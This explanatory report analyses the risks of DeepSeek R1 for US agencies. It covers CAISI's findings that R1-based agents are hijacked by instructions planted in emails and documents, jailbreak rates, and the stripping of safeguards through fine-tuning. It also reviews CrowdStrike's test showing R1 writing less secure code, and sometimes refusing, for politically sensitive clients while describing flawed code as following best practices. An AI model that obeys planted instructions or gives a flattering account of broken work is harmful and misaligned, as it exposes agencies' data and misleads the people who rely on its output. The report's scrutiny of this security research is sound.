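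Supporters of exclusion responded to the 2025 evaluation immediately. Representative LaHood hoped it would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the spread of easily subverted Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids". The evidence only partly fits LaHood's bill, because the Senate version might not cover an agent that an agency built on downloaded weights.

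In June 2026, Remler (2026) still listed the hijacking figure among the dangers of Chinese AI in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Remler writes in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, although CAISI had measured this on a 2025 model and DeepSeek had since released V4. CAISI's May 2026 report on V4 Pro covers only capability and cost. Remler's six recommendations include faster risk assessments, security alerts and more testing, but not a ban on government purchases.

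### What the rates mean for an agency

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user. If someone else can get R1 to write ransomware, that doesn't endanger a civil servant who asks it to shorten a memo. Removing DeepSeek from agencies also doesn't keep it from criminals, who can download the weights. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open model can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. *Illusory Safety* (2025), another FAR.AI study, found that further training could strip the safeguards from the closed models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as well as from a smaller version of R1.

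Jailbreak rates matter more when an agency lets the public use its model, for instance in a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. A user could make the chatbot produce something dangerous or embarrassing under the agency's name. The agency would need filters to prevent this, and on Cisco's figures it would need them as much for Llama as for R1.

Hijacking endangers the agency itself. The attacker needs no account and may only have to send an email, and the AI agent that reads it may have access to staff files and passwords. The danger remains when an American company hosts the model, because the weights are the same. The Homeland Security order bans DeepSeek's models wherever they run, so CAISI's hijacking result is better evidence for the ban than the iPhone study the order cites.

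Buying American models does not remove the danger of hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, though some much more often than others. An agency would still have to limit what any agent can access and have a person approve risky actions. If it used a DeepSeek model only to summarise documents, with no access to email or other tools, instructions planted in a document could distort the summary but could not make the model send anything out.

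## CrowdStrike's test of code written for politically sensitive clients

In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported a weakness in R1 that, unlike jailbreaks and hijacking, needs no attacker. According to *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote insecure code more often when its instructions included politically sensitive details irrelevant to the task, such as that the client was in Tibet. CrowdStrike put the increase at "up to 50%". Its example is a rise from 19% to 27.2%, and chance could account for much of that.

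### Fifty tasks and 121 wordings

CrowdStrike ran the full-size R1 weights directly, so that filters on DeepSeek's app or programming interface could not affect the answers. It compiled 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases, web development and cryptography. Across these tasks, it varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model before any user's request. The basic version told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike then added a type of client ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Taiwan", "run by Uyghurs"), or both.

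The published list gives 121 wordings if CrowdStrike used 13 named organisations on their own and combined each of 12 types of client with each of 9 places or groups, with "none" included in both counts. R1 did every task five times under each wording, which makes 250 answers per wording and 30,250 in all.

A second language model graded the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its grading, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 answers by the same rules, and the grading model was right about 91% of them. Random errors would make a real difference between wordings harder to detect rather than create a false one. Bias against the trigger words would be a bigger problem, since the grading model might give a program a worse score for having "Falun Gong" in its comments. CrowdStrike does not report whether the grading model was given the client's identity.

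CrowdStrike ran the same test on other models and describes three of them. Two are unnamed Western open-weight models, and the third is one of the smaller versions of R1, trained on the full model's answers.

### What R1 wrote, and what it refused to write

With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, the cybersecurity columnist Tom Uren (2025) puts the rate for one of the Western models at 16%, so R1's baseline is respectable. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet.

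R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike could read the reasoning R1 wrote before refusing. The model sometimes noted that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and drew up a detailed plan for the program, often with snippets of code, then replied only that it could not help. No outside filter was running, so R1 must have learned to do this in training. CrowdStrike's term for this behavior, an "intrinsic kill switch", is dramatic for a refusal, but the finding is solid because the gap in refusal rates is far too large to be luck.

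In one test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to handle PayPal payments. R1 wrote a sound program when the prompt named no client. When the prompt said the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, read users' data in an unsafe way and wrote invalid PHP, the language it was meant to use. Its response still described the code as following "PayPal's best practices".

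The other example was a follow-up test in which CrowdStrike used a longer prompt, with several trigger words, to request a website for a Uyghur group. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form, a database of users and an administrator's panel, but it never checked who was logged in. Anyone could open the panel and see the members' details, a serious flaw in a site for a persecuted minority. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 protected the stored passwords badly or not at all.

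For comparison, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek to build a website for a football fan club. Those sites also had flaws, but CrowdStrike described them as "by no means as severe". It gives no counts for the fan club sites, so readers can't check the size of the difference.

### The figures from September

CrowdStrike had already given some results to The Washington Post in September 2025. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the newspaper's article at length, and the quoted numbers look different from the November ones.

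| Client named in the prompt | Answers with vulnerable code | Published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19% | November |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | September |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | November |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | September |

The two baselines probably differ because they describe different prompts. The 19% is for prompts that name no client, while the 22.8% seems to be for prompts about an industrial control system with no place or group attached. If both come from the same run, almost half of R1's rise from 19% to 27.2% came from mentioning an industrial control system, and "based in Tibet" added the other 4.4 percentage points. Both accounts give a 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong, which suggests but doesn't prove that they share data.

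The Islamic State figure is the most striking of the four, and CrowdStrike left it out of the November post, which concentrates on topics that the Chinese Communist Party finds sensitive. R1 refused 61% of Islamic State requests, so the 42.1% may rest on only about 100 answers. Even so, it is more than three standard errors (the typical size of a chance variation) above 22.8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But Beijing is not alone in its hostility to the Islamic State. A reader commenting under Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* asked whether anyone wanted DeepSeek to write perfect code for the group, and The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* notes that Western models also refuse terrorism-related requests.

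### How much of the Tibet result could be chance

The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". A reader who sees only that last figure could easily think that half of the code was insecure, when almost three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan client passed.

The comparison between the Tibetan client and no client uses only a small part of the 30,250 answers. If each wording had 250 answers, R1 wrote vulnerable code about 48 times with no client and 68 times for the Tibetan one, a difference of a little over two standard errors. For a single comparison chosen in advance, that would be fairly good evidence, since chance alone would produce a rise that large only about once in 70 tries. But CrowdStrike tried 120 wordings besides the baseline, so one or two would be expected to show a rise that large even if none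 of them had any effect.

The same comparison against 22.8% is weaker still. That would be 57 vulnerable answers against 68, or about one standard error.

These calculations are rough and may understate the evidence for CrowdStrike's finding. They assume that every answer is independent and equally likely to be wrong, but R1 probably gets some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. If so, the totals vary less by chance than the calculations assume, and the rise is less likely to be due to chance.

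CrowdStrike's better argument than its example is that several additions had statistically significant effects, among which it names Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Each place or group appears in 12 wordings, so pooling them would give up to 3,000 answers for each, enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points. The effect may well be real, but a statistically significant effect can still be small. CrowdStrike does not publish the pooled rates, explain how it tested for significance, or say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons.

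Uren also called the result "genuinely concerning" but suspected that CrowdStrike "might be cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He noted that it gave a rate for one very specific client but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or the rest of Tibet, and assumed those rates were not as bad. The September coverage supports him, since it described requests for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong as only "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code. CrowdStrike had partly anticipated this criticism, warning in its post that R1 will not write insecure code every time a trigger word appears. It could answer the rest by publishing all 121 rates, which it must have the data to calculate.

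CrowdStrike also leaves out the Western models' rates with trigger words, giving only their baseline rates, so its post does not show whether naming Tibet or the Uyghurs made those models' code worse as well.

### An attempt to repeat the test

At least one team has tried to reproduce the effect, and it failed. The team worked in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and its account comes from a forum user, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. The team compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a neutral control in four ways:

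- It copied CrowdStrike's approach on 20 tasks, with five answers to each and an AI judge scoring from 1 to 5.
- It replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws.
- It checked whether R1 became worse at programming in general, leaving security aside.
- It ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that Meta and CrowdStrike developed together, and graded the code with software that scans for known weaknesses.

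None of these tests showed a noticeable difference. In the general programming test, R1 kept solving problems normally even when the prompt described a company that promoted Falun Gong and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the team added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

The first test was too small to settle much. With 100 answers per wording, a rise of 8 points would be less than one and a half standard errors and easy to miss. Its judge also rated about 85% of R1's answers vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. A commenter who read the answers thought the judge was right and that R1 was writing very insecure code. The gap between 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% shows how heavily these rates depend on the tasks and the grader.

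The CyberSecEval test is harder to dismiss. It did not rely on an AI judge, and if each wording got all 282 samples, a rise as large as CrowdStrike's should have shown up about as clearly as it did in CrowdStrike's own data. The team was still cautious about its failure to reproduce the finding, noting that CrowdStrike had left out many details of the design and that its own members had no background in security. The results are evidence against a large effect that appears regardless of the task, but they could not rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points.

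These findings all concern R1. CrowdStrike suggested that later Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, could have similar biases, but it published no results for them. No one seems to have published a test of trigger words on DeepSeek's V4 either.

### Accident or sabotage

Helen Toner of Georgetown University told The Washington Post, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that people had worried about politically slanted code "largely without evidence". In September, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and other experts listed deliberate sabotage directed by the Chinese government as one of three possible explanations. By November, CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models to write insecure code, but said it did not know the cause.

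CrowdStrike thinks the insecure code could be an unintended result of political training. China's rules for generative AI services require them to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. That training could have caused what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing makes it behave badly in areas the training didn't cover. In the 2025 experiment that CrowdStrike cites, researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Under CrowdStrike's explanation, R1 would have learned to associate a word like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association would then have affected whatever it wrote for them, including code.

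The pattern of flaws looks more like an accident than deliberate sabotage. R1 wrote acceptable code for the Tibetan client most of the time, and some of its bad code, such as a payment page that didn't run, would have been useless to a spy. The most secure code in the test was for American clients, according to Tom's Hardware, though Beijing would presumably like to get into American systems too. Sabotage is still possible, since a careful saboteur might prefer occasional flaws because they are harder to notice, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

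Meyers and the other experts also raised the possibility of uneven training data. Code connected with Tibet may be scarcer or worse than code connected with the United States, and R1 may have imitated it. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) gives some reason to consider another explanation. It traces models' geopolitical leanings to post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds. In one experiment, Alibaba's Qwen rated invented countries, so it could not draw on remembered facts about them. It ranked the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" first and the English-sounding "Bretherland" last, while a model from the French company Mistral ranked Bretherland first. But post-training shifted only three of the four Chinese models towards China, only Qwen's shift was statistically significant, and the fourth model shifted the other way. The experiments also measured opinions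 about countries, so the findings may not apply to code.

A more mundane possible explanation is that the additions confused the model. One Slashdot commenter argued that R1 wastes effort working out why a to-do list for a Falun Gong member should differ from any other to-do list. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerable code as prompts become less clear, complete and consistent, and a request for routine code "for an industrial control system run by Uyghurs" is odd. Confusion would also explain why R1 did worse when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system with no political content. CrowdStrike's list makes this explanation hard to test, because the United States is the only place or group on it that isn't politically sensitive in China. The list has no client "based in Norway" or "run by Methodists", for example, which would be just as irrelevant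 to the task without touching on Chinese politics.

### How the finding changed in the retelling

Six days after CrowdStrike's post, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, published a policy brief titled *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The word "intentionally" contradicts CrowdStrike's view of the most likely cause, because CrowdStrike doubted that sabotage was involved.

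The brief, by Jack Burnham and Leah Siskind, also misstates a piece of evidence. They write that R1 added vulnerabilities only after its reasoning had ended, and they take this as a sign of built-in bias rather than poor training data. CrowdStrike reported that pattern for refusals, not for flaws in code. Burnham and Siskind also list Xinjiang among the trigger words, which CrowdStrike did not test. From this they argue that Congress should ban Chinese models, including open ones, from government devices and critical infrastructure, and extend the ban to contractors.

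VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* went further, saying "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." The article claims that the flaws in the Uyghur website disappeared when the researchers made the same request for a neutral client, but CrowdStrike had found flaws in the fan club sites as well. The headline is also wrong, because CrowdStrike counted answers containing vulnerable code, not individual bugs.

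Representative LaHood, a sponsor of the bill to take DeepSeek off government devices, told Politico the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren, who quotes the remark, judged it "not entirely justified" from a narrow technical point of view. LaHood's remark was not really a response to the study. *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*, published by his office, shows that he and Gottheimer used almost the same sentence in a letter to state governors in March, eight months before CrowdStrike's post. That letter was about DeepSeek collecting users' data, which is a separate problem from R1 writing flawed code.

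### Why moving the model would not help

This flaw is in R1's weights, unlike those in DeepSeek's app and website, so if the effect is real, an agency would get it from R1 on any server. A host's filters would be little help because they screen for dangerous or offensive text, not for coding flaws such as a missing password check. The smaller R1 often showed even stronger biases, which suggests that the effect can pass into models that other developers train on R1's answers.

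CrowdStrike's study, like CAISI's hijacking result, is therefore more relevant to the Homeland Security order's ban on the models than the iPhone study is. It only partly matches the order's warning about malware and vulnerabilities in the models, because CrowdStrike reported no malware and the vulnerabilities it found were in programs that R1 wrote.

The risk to a particular agency would depend on its work. The closest match to most federal offices on CrowdStrike's list is a government organisation based in the USA. The company has not published R1's rate for that wording, but the good results for American clients suggest that it was low. A State Department office that deals with Tibet would have more reason to worry. Even if its staff never typed "Tibet" into a system prompt, the word could easily appear in the project files that a coding assistant reads. CrowdStrike tested only system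 prompts, so it is unclear whether a word in a file would have the same effect.

CrowdStrike advises organisations to test any coding assistant in the setting where they will use it and not to rely on public benchmarks. They would need to check any model's code, since even the Western model in Uren's comparison wrote vulnerable code about one time in six.
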